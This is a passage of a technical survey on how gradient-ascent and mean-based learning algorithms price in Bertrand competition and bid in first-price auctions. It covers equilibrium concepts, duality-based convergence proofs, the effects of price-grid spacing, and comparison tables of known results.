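Suppose two firms both charge a price $k+1$ grid steps above cost. One firm then switches to drawing its price uniformly at random from the $k$ grid prices strictly between cost and the original price. Every price it can draw undercuts the other firm and wins the whole market.

Let $s_j$ be the profit from serving the whole market at $j$ steps above cost. The firm currently earns $s_{k+1}/2$, and the lottery would earn it

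$$\frac{s_1+s_2+\cdots+s_k}{k}.$$

With fixed demand, $s_j$ is $j$ steps, so the lottery earns $(1+2+\cdots+k)/k=(k+1)/2$ steps. This equals the firm's current share, so the deviation leaves its profit unchanged.

If profit is strictly concave, the deviation pays. Pair each price $j$ steps above cost with the one $k+1-j$ steps above it. The two lie symmetrically between cost and the tied price, so together they earn more than those two endpoints do:

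$$s_j+s_{k+1-j}>s_0+s_{k+1}=s_{k+1}.$$

The average profit in the lottery is therefore more than $s_{k+1}/2$. A third firm has a similar effect, because it cuts each firm's current share from a half to a third without reducing the profit from the lottery. The table gives examples for firms without costs on a grid with steps of 0.1.

| Common price | Two firms, fixed demand: stay / lottery | Three firms, fixed demand: stay / lottery | Two firms, demand $1-p$: stay / lottery |
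|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.067 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.105 / 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.167 / 0.25 | 0.125 / 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.333 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.183 |

Undercutting by a single step would be far more profitable than the lottery. With two firms and fixed demand, a firm at 0.5 could earn 0.4 by moving to 0.4. But swap regret measures the gain from such replacements, and gradient ascent does not guarantee that this gain will be small. Gradient ascent does rule out gains from the lottery, a weaker deviation that is just strong enough to show that prices become competitive, except with two firms and fixed demand, where the theorems do not settle the outcome.

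### How the proof combines the deviations

The calculation compares the lottery with a tie one step above the lottery's highest price. The actual test is broader, because a set replacement must treat all prices outside the lottery alike. In deviation $k$, the firm keeps the $k$ prices just above cost and replaces every other price with an even lottery over those $k$ prices. Under deviation 1, a firm posts 0.1 even when both firms would otherwise have posted 0.5, and its profit in that round falls from 0.125 to 0.09 under demand $1-p$. So no single deviation shows that high prices are impossible.

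Ahunbay and Bichler therefore look for a weight $\varepsilon_k\geq0$ for each deviation such that the weighted sum of all firms' gains is positive at every price combination that is not a Nash equilibrium and never negative at one that is. In a semicoarse equilibrium, no deviation is profitable on average, so the weighted sum cannot be positive on average. Since the sum is never negative, any price combination where it is positive must have probability zero.

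This is an application of linear-programming duality. The original problem is to choose the semicoarse equilibrium that puts the most probability on combinations other than Nash equilibria. The dual problem is to choose the weights that give the lowest upper bound on that probability. By duality, the two problems have the same optimal value, so if the probability is always zero, there must be weights that give an upper bound of zero.

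The proof finds them by induction, starting just above cost. It sets $\varepsilon_1=1$ and then chooses each further weight so that the weighted sum stays the same when the lowest posted price rises by one step. With $m$ firms at the lowest cost, this gives

$$\varepsilon_\ell=\frac{(\varepsilon_1+\cdots+\varepsilon_{\ell-1})\,(s_{\ell+1}-s_\ell)}{\dfrac{m}{\ell}(s_1+\cdots+s_\ell)-s_{\ell+1}}$$

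for prices below the monopoly price, and zero from there on. The central calculation ensures that the denominator is positive.

With two firms, demand $1-p$ and steps of 0.1, the weights are 1, 1.25, 1.01 and 0.33. The table shows the firms' combined gain from each deviation before weighting, then the weighted sum.

| Lowest price posted | Deviation 1 | Deviation 2 | Deviation 3 | Deviation 4 | Weighted sum |
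|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.11 | 0.056 |

Deviation 1 fails at prices of 0.3 and above, but each new deviation more than offsets the earlier ones' losses at the price where it first applies. Above the monopoly price of 0.5, the firms' joint profit falls, so every deviation becomes more attractive and the proof needs no further weights.

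The rows also cover rounds in which only one firm posts the lowest price, because the two firms' combined profit is the same as in a tie, and so is their combined profit from separately deviating to a lottery over lower prices. Any other profitable deviations by the higher-priced firm add to the sum. The remaining cases, in which the lowest price is 0 or 0.1, also give a positive sum unless both firms post 0 or both post 0.1.

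Firms with higher costs need only one extra test, which replaces any price below the firm's own cost with one drawn uniformly at random from the prices at or above that cost. This replacement never reduces the firm's profit.

The proof uses concavity only up to the monopoly price, so the theorems also hold for some demand functions that do not meet their stated condition. For example, with no costs and demand $e^{-4p}$, profit is strictly concave only up to a price of 0.5. The monopoly price is 0.25, so the same weights still work on a grid that includes that price.

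### How much the theorem says about finite play

The weights also limit how often play can be outside equilibrium over a finite number of rounds. In the two-firm example, the weighted sum is at least 0.02 at every combination other than a Nash equilibrium, and the weights add up to about 3.6 for each firm. If each firm's average gain from every deviation is at most $r$, play can be outside equilibrium at most about $359r$ of the time. Cai and colleagues' bound guarantees that this share is at most 10 per cent only after about 8.6 million rounds, even on this coarse grid.

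With two firms, the guarantee weakens as demand becomes less sensitive to price. The denominator in the formula for the weights then approaches zero, and the weights grow without limit. Ahunbay and Bichler ran into the same problem in their computations, where markets close to fixed demand tended to make the solver numerically unstable.

A firm also needs full feedback to calculate the gradient. Other gradient methods estimate the direction from the outcomes of the actions they try. The theorems don't cover proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method of this type, but *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that it also moved towards the Nash equilibrium in simulated Bertrand markets with both identical and differentiated goods.

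### The worst case on a grid of 50 steps

Ahunbay and Bichler also computed how far each type of equilibrium can be from competitive prices. For two firms without costs, demand $1-p$ and the grid $0, 0.02, \ldots, 1$, they searched for the CCE and the semicoarse equilibrium with the highest average sum of squared prices.

There are too many tests to list, because 51 prices allow more than two quadrillion set replacements for each firm, and even more cycles. The conditions on $Q$ and $q$ describe all the tests at once, using a number of variables that grows only with the square of the number of prices. They give a linear program with about 10,000 variables and 5,000 equations. Its dual, the search for weights, was easier to solve reliably.

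The worst CCE spread its probability over prices far above equilibrium, while the worst semicoarse equilibrium had both firms posting 0.02, one step above cost, with probability 1.

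## How the spacing of prices changes the result

The same search gives a very different result when demand is fixed and the two firms have equal costs. Ahunbay and Bichler ran it for a first-price auction between two bidders who both value the item at 1. This auction is the same as the pricing game without costs if we read each bid $b$ as the price $1-b$. On the grid 0, 0.02, …, 1, the worst semicoarse equilibrium is far from competitive prices.

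Ahunbay and Bichler then squared every bid, which changes the prices to

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{50}\right)^2,\qquad m=0,1,\ldots,50.$$

This grid has the same number of prices and the same end points as before, but it is sparse near cost and dense near the top. It begins 0, 0.040, 0.078 and ends 0.9984, 0.9996, 1. In the worst semicoarse equilibrium on this grid, both firms post only the two lowest prices, 0 and 0.040.

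### A test that exactly breaks even

In the convergence proof, a firm picks at random among the lower prices, each with equal probability. With two firms, fixed demand and equal steps between prices, this earns the firm exactly as much on average as tying with its rival. The table shows the effect of different spacing on three grids of ten steps.

| Steps above cost | Equal steps: price, stay / lottery | Denser at high prices: price, stay / lottery | Denser near cost: price, stay / lottery |
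|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2, 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.36, 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.04, 0.02 / 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.51, 0.255 / 0.275 | 0.09, 0.045 / 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.75, 0.375 / 0.425 | 0.25, 0.125 / 0.075 |
| 10 | 1, 0.50 / 0.50 | 1, 0.50 / 0.68 | 1, 0.50 / 0.32 |

A firm that uses the lottery usually wins the whole market with little loss of margin when most of the lower prices are just below the tied price, but it usually loses too much margin when most of them are near cost.

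A grid that is denser at high prices has the same effect as falling demand, because the firms' profits depend only on what a monopolist would earn at each step of the grid. On the squared grid, a monopolist earns $x(2-x)$ at the step a fraction $x$ of the way up, which is also the profit from an equally spaced price $x$ under demand $2-p$. This profit is strictly concave in $x$, so the theorem for two firms with falling demand covers the squared grid and proves the computed result.

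A far smaller change in spacing is enough. If we change each price $x$ on the equally spaced grid to $x+0.01\,x(1-x)$, no price rises by more than 0.0025, but profit becomes strictly concave in the number of steps, so every semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

### High prices that pass every test

On the equally spaced grid, a semicoarse equilibrium with high prices is easy to construct. Suppose two firms post the same price as each other in every round, cycling repeatedly through 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. This extends the cycle 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, which passed all the tests on a grid of three prices. Each firm earns 2.75 over each ten-round cycle, at an average transaction price of 0.55.

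No cycle replacement raises a firm's profit. When a firm swaps its price for a neighbouring one in the ring, it sells only if the new price is lower, and the lower of two prices never exceeds their average. No set replacement raises profit either, though many leave it unchanged. For example, a firm that always posts 0.5 earns 0.5 in each of five rounds and 0.25 in a sixth, for the same total of 2.75.

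The construction works for any number of equal steps. The average price is 0.51 with 50 prices and approaches half the monopoly price as the grid becomes finer. Refining an equally spaced grid therefore does not bring the semicoarse equilibria closer to competition. On the ten-step grid that is denser at high prices, the corresponding cycle is not an equilibrium, because each firm earns 3.58 by following it and would earn 4.16 by always posting 0.64.

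A finer price grid can narrow the range of predicted outcomes when firms do not know one another's costs. In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) extend semicoarse equilibrium to auctions in which each bidder knows only its own value, much as a seller may know only its own cost. They find that in many such auctions the set of semicoarse equilibria shrinks towards the continuous game's unique equilibrium as the grid gets finer, even where the set of CCEs remains large.

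### Why copies of a price matter

Listing the price 0.2 twice leaves the CEs and CCEs the same once we add the probabilities of the two entries together. Both entries earn the same against any rival, so the duplicate gives the firm no new way to gain by deviating. Small changes to the prices themselves also have little effect on the sets of CEs and CCEs.

A gradient learner, however, compares each entry with the average over all entries, and a copy changes that average. In the earlier example, the firm's prices of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 earn 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15 against a rival at 0.3. The table shows how one update with a step size of 1 changes the total probability of each price, provided no entry reaches zero.

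| Entries on the list | Change at 0.1 | Change at 0.2 | Change at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each price once | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 twice | −0.0625 | +0.075 | −0.0125 |
| 0.1 twice | −0.075 | +0.0625 | +0.0125 |

When each price is listed once, 0.3 earns exactly the average profit, so the firm keeps choosing it with the same probability. Listing 0.2 twice raises the average, so the firm starts to choose 0.3 less often. Listing 0.1 twice lowers the average, so the firm starts to choose 0.3 more often, even though undercutting would earn it more. Several closely spaced prices affect the average in much the same way as several copies of one price.

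### Weighted deviations

Ahunbay and Bichler turn this observation into a general result. Let $w(a)$ be the number of copies of price $a$. While all probabilities stay positive, one update changes the total probability of $a$ by

$$\eta\,w(a)\left[u(a)-\frac{\sum_b w(b)\,u(b)}{\sum_b w(b)}\right],$$

where $u(a)$ is what the price would have earned. The long-run tests change accordingly:

- **Set replacement.** Each price in the lottery now has a probability proportional to its weight.
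- **Cycle replacement.** A price $a$ in the ring moves to one of its two neighbours with total probability $\delta/w(a)$, where $\delta$ is the smallest weight in the ring, and otherwise stays where it is.

A distribution that passes these tests is a weighted semicoarse equilibrium. With equal weights, the tests are the original ones.

Suppose the weights on an equally spaced grid rise with the price, so that 0.1 has weight 1, 0.2 has weight 2, and so on. If both firms post 1, the lottery over the nine lower prices above cost now earns 0.63 on average, while the tie still earns 0.5. Ahunbay and Bichler prove that, with any strictly increasing weights, every price combination with positive probability in a weighted semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. They assume that at least two firms share the lowest cost and that profit is weakly concave, which includes the case of fixed demand.

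With two firms and fixed demand, it is an equilibrium for both to price two steps above cost. Changing the weights cannot remove this equilibrium, because the weights do not affect the profit from any price.

The firm can get the same result without actual copies by dividing each probability by $\sqrt{w(a)}$, running ordinary gradient ascent on the rescaled numbers, and converting the result back. This effectively gives each price its own step size, and the firm learns faster about prices with larger weights. The weights no longer have to be whole numbers, and they can be as close to equal as we like.

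Ahunbay and Bichler also allow transformations that mix the probabilities of different prices. If $x=Py$ converts the transformed numbers $y$ back into probabilities, the tests depend on the matrix $Z=PP^{\top}$. Earlier, $Q$ and $q$ described how a deviation moves probability between prices. Here $Q$ must still be symmetric, but the two conditions that keep probabilities valid now apply to $ZQ$ and $Zq$. Plain weights are the special case in which $Z$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. None of these transformations changes the Nash equilibria, and a learner that uses them still has no external regret in the long run.

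### Does gradient ascent stay at high prices?

The computation on the equally spaced grid does not answer this question. Any distribution that gradient learners produce must pass the semicoarse tests, but they may not be able to produce every distribution that passes. Each update depends continuously on profits, so over any fixed number of rounds, a small enough change in the prices leaves the firms' behaviour almost unchanged. But a tiny change from equal spacing can take the tests from allowing an average price of 0.55 to ruling out everything except Nash equilibria. This suggests that the tests are too weak at equal spacing, although it does not prove that long-run play is competitive.

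Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026) proved this in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*. In pricing terms, two firms share the lowest cost, demand is fixed, and prices lie on an equally spaced grid that starts one step above that cost. If both firms use projected gradient ascent with suitable step sizes, which may differ between them, the share of time in which either posts a price more than two grid steps above cost tends to zero. Any other firms may behave in any way that keeps their prices above their own costs.

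The proof eliminates prices from the top, as in the analysis of mean-based learners, but it must justify each elimination differently. Under gradient ascent, a firm may keep playing an action for a share of the time that does not shrink to zero, even when another action is better against everything its rivals could do. For each stage, Ahunbay and colleagues construct a bounded function of the two firms' probabilities that tends to rise whenever one of them posts the highest remaining price. Because the function is bounded, the firm must post that price less and less often. A further theorem combines the functions from all stages into one, so the argument still holds when firms occasionally return to eliminated prices.

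The quadratic functions that generate the semicoarse tests are not enough for two firms, so Ahunbay and colleagues add cubic functions. With these, the replacement lottery depends on the firm's current price probabilities. When a firm replaces its highest price, the lottery gives extra weight to the price one step below, and this extra weight grows with how often the firm posts the highest price.

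With the prices 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a firm that always posts 0.3 would replace it with 0.2 seven times out of eight and with 0.1 otherwise. Against a rival at 0.3, this lottery earns 0.1875, compared with 0.15 from tying. If the firm posts 0.3 only a tenth of the time and the other two prices equally often, the lottery gives 0.2 a probability of 0.5375 and earns 0.154, so the gain is small but no longer zero. Two firms that repeat the cycle 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 pass every semicoarse test but fail this one.

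The theorem does not determine whether prices end up one or two steps above cost, since both are equilibria. It also applies only to time averages. It gives no practical estimate of how long convergence takes, because the proof shows that the stage functions can be combined but does not give the weight each one needs. The theorem does not cover grids that are denser near cost, where the uniform lottery earns less than the tie.

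### What to report about a grid

A modeller should give enough detail for a reader to reconstruct every price. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), for example, uses 20 equally spaced prices, in a range that extends below the equilibrium price and above the joint-profit-maximising price by 10 per cent of the distance between them. Those two prices are about 1.47 and 2.62, so the grid runs from roughly 1.36 to 2.74 in steps of 0.07.

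The result also depends on where cost lies between two grid prices. Let $s$ be the step size and $o$ the margin at the lowest price above cost. With two firms and fixed demand, the lottery earns $(o-s)/2$ more than the tie, whatever the tied price. The difference is zero only when $o=s$. If $o>s$, the semicoarse tests are enough to prove convergence to the lowest price above cost, or to cost itself if the grid includes it.

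*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) uses a grid with the opposite property. It has 100 equally spaced prices from 0.01 to 10 and a cost of 2, so the two lowest prices above cost are 2.028 and 2.129. Both are equilibrium prices, but the margin at the second is more than four times the margin at the first. With fixed demand, 2.129 would therefore remain an equilibrium if there were four firms instead of two.

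Modellers should therefore calculate the equilibria of the grid they use. With two firms and fixed demand, a common price is an equilibrium whenever the margin at the next lower price is at most half as large. If firms have no costs and prices double at each step, as in 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, …, 0.64, every price on the grid is an equilibrium, so a simulation that ends at 0.64 is not evidence of supra-competitive pricing.

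A finer grid also gives an algorithm more to explore. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms for two million steps on grids that covered the same range with different numbers of prices. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200, but prices stayed above the competitive level on every grid. The paper attributes the decline to the fixed amount of exploration, which the algorithms had to spread over many more situations. A study that varies the grid should also vary the length of training, to separate the effect of price spacing from the effect of limited exploration.

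How much detail a theorem requires about the price grid depends on the learning rule. Nisan and Zerah's result for domination-avoiding learners under smooth demand applies to any finite grid, provided the largest gap between neighbouring prices is within a limit. For gradient learners under all-or-nothing demand, a modeller should also report the full list of prices, any duplicates, and any difference in step size between prices.

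## First-price auctions as the same game in reverse

In a first-price auction, buyers submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins it and pays its own bid. With fixed demand, the pricing game is the same auction in reverse: the seller with the lowest price wins the sale and receives that price. Results about learning bidders therefore apply directly to learning sellers, and they settle some cases that the pricing theorems leave open.

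### Translating prices into bids

A firm with cost $c$ that posts the price $p$ corresponds to a bidder with value $v=1-c$ who bids $b=1-p$. The lowest price becomes the highest bid, and the winner earns the same in both games:

$$v-b=(1-c)-(1-p)=p-c.$$

Suppose two firms have costs of 0.2 and 0.3 and post prices of 0.5 and 0.6. They become bidders with values of 0.8 and 0.7 who bid 0.5 and 0.4. The winner earns 0.3 in both games. Conversely, bidders with values of 1 and 0.9 who both bid 0.7 become firms with costs of 0 and 0.1 that both charge 0.3. Their expected profits are 0.15 and 0.10 in both games.

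An equally spaced price grid becomes an equally spaced bid grid. Pricing below cost becomes bidding above one's value, and high prices for customers become low revenue for the auctioneer.

The two games are no longer equivalent when demand falls as the price rises. To match demand of $1-p$, an auction would have to give the winner a quantity equal to its bid, so that a bid of 0.6 brought twice as much of the good as a bid of 0.3. A standard auction sells one item whatever the winning bid. Auction theorems therefore apply only to fixed demand, where two equal firms have the weakest incentive to undercut.

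### How low revenue can fall

*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) proves that every CE of the auction gives the same outcomes as a mixture of pure Nash equilibria. The auctioneer always receives at least the second-highest value, so in pricing terms customers never pay more than the second-lowest cost. Bids are continuous, so this bound includes no allowance for grid steps. The theorem holds for any values, even when bidders can bid above their values.

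The proof resembles Jann and Schottmüller's for equal costs, in which a firm replaces its highest prices with a slightly lower one. Here the firm prices just below a narrow band at the top of the range of transaction prices. This deviation raises profit for whichever of the two lowest-cost firms makes at most half of the sales in that band.

CCEs can be far less competitive. In the worst case for two bidders with a value of 1, both submit the same random bid, which is at most $x$ with probability $1/(e(1-x))$. This is the distribution $B/p$ from the pricing game, with $p=1-x$ and $B=1/e$. The average bid is $1-2/e\approx0.264$. In the pricing game, the two firms together earned $2/e\approx0.736$ of the monopoly profit, so the two shares add up to one, as expected. For $n$ bidders with equal values, Feldman and colleagues find a lowest revenue of $1-n/e^{n-1}$ times the value, which also matches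 the pricing result.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with only four bids. Two bidders with a value of 1 always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each a quarter of the time. In pricing terms, they charge 1, 0.54, 0.36 or 0.27. Each earns 0.271 on average, and neither could earn more than 0.27 by switching to a fixed price, so this is a CCE by a small margin.

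Feldman and colleagues also show that when bidders' values differ, revenue in a CCE is at least 26 per cent of the second-highest value, however many bidders there are. The bidder with the highest value always wins in a CE, but not always in a CCE. The winner's value in a CCE averages at least 81 per cent of the highest value if nobody bids above their own value, and at least 63 per cent if such bids are allowed. The corresponding loss of efficiency in the pricing game arises when a firm with higher costs makes the sale.

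### Mean-based bidders who settle down

Kolumbus and Nisan show that mean-based learners with no external regret cannot converge to most of these CCEs. If the joint distribution of past play converges, the limit must be what they call a co-undominated CCE. In such an equilibrium, no bidder uses a bid if another bid would do at least as well against every bid the rival uses and strictly better against at least one.

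The four-bid example fails this test. A bid of 0 wins half the time when the rival also bids 0 and never otherwise, so a bid of 0.01 does better in the first case and no worse in the others. In pricing terms, a firm that sometimes charges 1 would do better to charge 0.99. The same comparison rules out any high price as the highest price both firms charge.

If play between two mean-based bidders on a grid converges, the bidder with the higher value therefore almost always wins and pays about the second-highest value. Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations of multiplicative weights reached this outcome with values of 1 and 0.5 and with two values of 1. The equal-value case was perhaps the slowest of all their simulations.

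This also affects what users should tell such software. A bidder whose software ends up paying the rival's reported value is effectively in a second-price auction, so it does best by reporting its true value. Likewise, with fixed demand, a seller would gain nothing in the long run by giving its pricing software a false cost.

### When convergence is certain

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, prove that play converges when at least two bidders share the highest value. Values are whole numbers that stay fixed across rounds, and a bidder with value $v$ may bid $0,1,\ldots,v-1$. All bidders use mean-based algorithms, with full or bandit feedback. If the highest value is 10, subtracting each bid from 10 and dividing by 10 gives the price grid 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 for firms without costs.

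With three or more such firms, all of them end up pricing at 0.1 with probability one. Play converges both in time average and in the last iterate. The other firms have higher costs and can make no sales at that price.

With two such firms, the game usually has two equilibria, at prices of 0.1 and 0.2. In each run, the firms converge to one of them in time average with probability one. If they converge to 0.1, they also do so in the last iterate. Adding a third firm with a cost of 0.1 leaves only the equilibrium at 0.1, because that firm could profitably sell at 0.2, which would split the market three ways.

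This goes further than the elimination of prices that are never a best reply. With two firms and fixed demand, elimination leaves both 0.1 and 0.2, and would allow one firm to keep posting 0.1 while the other posts 0.2. Deng and colleagues rule this out by comparing the average past profits of the two prices. Let $f$ be the share of past rounds in which the rival posted a given price. Then

$$\bar u(0.1)-\bar u(0.2)=0.1\left[\tfrac12 f(0.1)-f(\text{above }0.2)\right].$$

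Rounds in which the rival posted 0.2 don't affect the comparison between 0.1 and 0.2, because both prices earn the same in them. As prices above 0.2 become a smaller share of the history, even a small share of rounds in which the rival posted 0.1 is enough to give 0.1 the higher average profit. Once one firm has posted 0.1 that often, the other switches to it, which leads the first firm to switch too. If neither firm ever reaches that share, both must be posting 0.2 almost all the time.

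### The proof by epochs

As in the pricing game with falling demand, high prices disappear one at a time, starting from the top. Once the firms rarely post anything above a price $p$, either the next price down or the lowest price has earned clearly more than $p$ on average, so a mean-based firm posts $p$ with probability at most $\gamma_t$.

The rest of the proof follows the structure of the one by Bichler and colleagues for finite games, with one epoch for each eliminated price. Each epoch makes the history at least $8NV$ times as long, where $N$ is the number of bidders and $V$ is an upper limit on their values. Deng and colleagues divide the epochs into short episodes that lengthen the history by a factor of only $1+1/(12NV)$. An episode is too short to change the averages much, so the comparison between prices holds throughout it.

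After the last elimination, the episodes continue forever and the permitted share of high prices shrinks to zero, which gives convergence in time average. If three or more firms tie for the lowest cost, there is also last-iterate convergence, because the lowest price then has such a clear advantage in the history that the probability of a firm posting any other price shrinks with $\gamma_t$.

The periods in the proof are so long that, for two bidders with a value of 4 and $\gamma_t=1/\sqrt t$, the proof needs about 30 billion rounds to show that bids of 0 and 1 have both become rare. Deng and colleagues simulated this auction for 2,000 rounds, and every run had settled by then.

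These simulations also show that which of the two equilibria play reaches depends on the algorithm. Expressed as prices, the grid is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An $\varepsilon$-greedy algorithm, which posts the price that has performed best so far and explores with probability $1/\sqrt t$, settled at 0.5 in 868 of 1,000 runs and at 0.25 in the other 132. Multiplicative weights settled at 0.25 in every run.

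Comparing average profits suggests why. An $\varepsilon$-greedy firm explores all prices equally often, so its exploration picks the two prices above 0.5 twice as often as it picks 0.25, which keeps 0.5 ahead. Multiplicative weights soon abandons those two prices, which earn much less, but keeps posting 0.25, which earns almost as much as 0.5. This shifts the advantage towards 0.25.

### Time average without last iterate

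For two bidders, Deng and colleagues construct a mean-based algorithm that converges in time average but not in the last iterate. In pricing terms, the example has three prices, at one, two and three steps above cost. Both firms almost always post the middle price and occasionally post the highest, with a frequency that falls roughly as $t^{-1/3}$. The occasional high prices keep the middle price slightly more profitable than the lowest one.

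The lead also shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/3}$, while the algorithm's threshold for classifying a price as inferior shrinks more slowly, as $t^{-1/4}$. The lowest price therefore never counts as inferior, and the algorithm can post it in any round. It does so in single rounds, each about 32 times later than the one before. With probability at least one half, the firms return to the lowest price infinitely often, although the share of such rounds tends to zero.

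In those rounds both firms post the lowest price, which is itself a Nash equilibrium, so the example shows that the firms need not settle on a single equilibrium. It still satisfies last-iterate convergence if that requires only that current play be close to some equilibrium. If instead only one firm switches to the lowest price, both algorithms are still mean-based, but play fails even this weaker requirement, because the other firm sells nothing in those rounds and would gain by matching the cut.

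### One bidder with the highest value

When one bidder values the item more than all the others, play may not converge to a Nash equilibrium in either sense. Deng and colleagues give an example with values of 10, 7 and 7, in which each bidder always makes the bid with the highest average past profit. In pricing terms, the three firms have costs of 0, 0.3 and 0.3. The firm with zero cost always charges 0.3, while its rivals repeat the price pairs (0.4, 0.9), (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.9).

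The rivals must price above their own cost, so they never sell. Since every price earns them nothing, they can choose among their prices arbitrarily. For the cheapest firm, 0.3 earns the most on average. But in every third round it could have charged 0.8 and still sold, so those rounds are not equilibria. Only the losing firms' posted prices differ from equilibrium. Customers pay 0.3 in every round, which is the competitive price when the other firms have a cost of 0.3.

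Similar behaviour appeared in simulations of 20,000 rounds with values of 8 and 6. Under $\varepsilon$-greedy learning, the bids went round in a cycle:

- The stronger bidder mostly bid 6, but its occasional random bids made 3 the best reply for the weaker one.
- The stronger bidder then found that 5 was enough to win.
- The weaker bidder rose to 5 to tie, and the stronger one returned to 6.

Under multiplicative weights, the stronger bidder seemed to settle at 6, but the weaker one did not settle.

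These results depend on how many bidders share the highest value. All the bidders use a mean-based algorithm, but Durmann and Kleber summarise the results as if they depended on how many bidders use one.

### The limits on permitted bids

Deng and colleagues do not allow bids at or above a bidder's own value, which in the pricing game means that every firm must price at least one step above its own cost. They argue that a rational bidder would soon learn to avoid such bids anyway. Bids above the value lose money when they win, but it is harder to learn to avoid a bid equal to the value. If two bidders with the highest value start by bidding that value, every possible bid earns zero or less, and neither learns that a lower bid could be profitable. Mean-based bidders can continue this way forever. In the pricing game, both firms would then be selling at cost, so lifting the restriction changes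 the exact prediction but does not make this outcome any worse for customers.

Two further limits are that values never change and that the target set contains only equilibria in pure strategies.

### Other payment rules and private values

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is always a best choice. Learning still works less well than in a first-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when two bidders with different values use multiplicative weights, the one with the higher value eventually always wins, but the average price is below the lower value, which is what the winner would pay if both bid truthfully. With values of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27.

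This happens because the weaker bidder stops learning. Once it always loses, all its bids earn zero, so their probabilities stop changing and it keeps making many low bids. The stronger bidder has no reason to react, because every bid above 0.5 wins at the same price. In the matching procurement auction, the cheapest seller serves the market at the second-lowest posted price. With costs of 0 and 0.5, customers would pay about 0.73 on average instead of 0.5.

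Users can also gain here by reporting a false value to their software. A user with a value of 0.4 would always lose to a rival with a value of 0.5 if they reported truthfully. If they report a value of 1, they win almost every time and pay less than 0.4 on average.

Zhe Feng and colleagues showed in 2021 that mean-based bidders learn to bid truthfully in a second-price auction if they all begin with a long period of uniformly random bids. The weaker bidder wins often enough in that period to learn that bidding its full value is best. Kolumbus and Nisan reach the competitive result in first-price auctions without such a period.

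Neither result extends to every auction in which winners pay their own bids. Kolumbus and Nisan also study the sale of two advertising slots, one of which gets twice as many clicks as the other. This resembles a market in which the higher-priced firm still sells half as much as the lower-priced one. When both bidders have the same value, the auctioneer gets 33 per cent of the total gains in the Nash equilibrium. When the bidders used multiplicative weights, the auctioneer got 31 per cent, and the two bids rose and fell together instead of varying independently.

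Feng and colleagues also studied first-price auctions with private values. Two bidders draw new values in each round, uniformly between 0 and 1, and each sees only its own. After a period of random bidding, mean-based learners converge to the equilibrium, in which each bids half its value. In the corresponding pricing game, a seller with cost $c$ would charge $(1+c)/2$.

Ahunbay and Bichler's *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) examines when low external regret is enough to bring play close to the Nash equilibrium in auctions where bidders have independent private values. It uses linear programs to test whether any CCE lies far from that equilibrium. The CCE is unique if payoff gradients are monotone, which roughly means that the incentive to move further in a direction weakens as the players move that way. In their later paper, Ahunbay and Bichler note that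 this condition fails in their computations for first-price auctions unless the distribution of values is concave, so that low values are at least as common as high ones. They consider this assumption very restrictive in practice.

### The two literatures side by side

The table compares results for auctions with known values and for pricing. "Strongest" means having the highest value in an auction or the lowest cost in pricing. The auction results on regret come from Feldman and colleagues, and those on mean-based learning come from Deng and colleagues. For gradient ascent, Ahunbay and Bichler translate their pricing theorem to auctions with three or more bidders, and Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin proved the result for two bidders in 2026.

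| Number of strongest | Learning rule | Auctions | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No external regret | Revenue is at least 26% of the second-highest value | Same result with fixed demand, by translation |
| One | No swap regret | Revenue is at least the second-highest value | Same result with fixed demand, by translation |
| One | Mean-based | Play may never settle at a Nash equilibrium | Same result with fixed demand, by translation |
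| Two | No external regret | Revenue can be as low as 26% of the value | Two firms can earn 74% of monopoly profit |
| Two | No swap regret | Revenue equals the value if bids are continuous | Prices are at most two steps above cost |
| Two | Mean-based | Both bid one step below value, or both two steps, in time average | With demand $1-p$, the lowest price above cost, in the last iterate |
| Two | Projected gradient ascent | Bids are at most two steps below value, in time average | With strictly concave profit, Nash equilibrium, in time average |
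| Three or more | No external regret | Revenue is at least 59% of the value with three equal bidders, 80% with four | Three equal firms earn at most 41% of monopoly profit, four at most 20% |
| Three or more | No swap regret | Revenue equals the value if bids are continuous | Prices are at most two steps above cost |
| Three or more | Mean-based | All bid one step below value, in the last iterate | With demand $1-p$, the lowest price above cost, in the last iterate |
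| Three or more | Projected gradient ascent | Nash equilibrium, in time average | With weakly concave profit, Nash equilibrium, in time average |

### A conjectured link between mean-based and gradient learning

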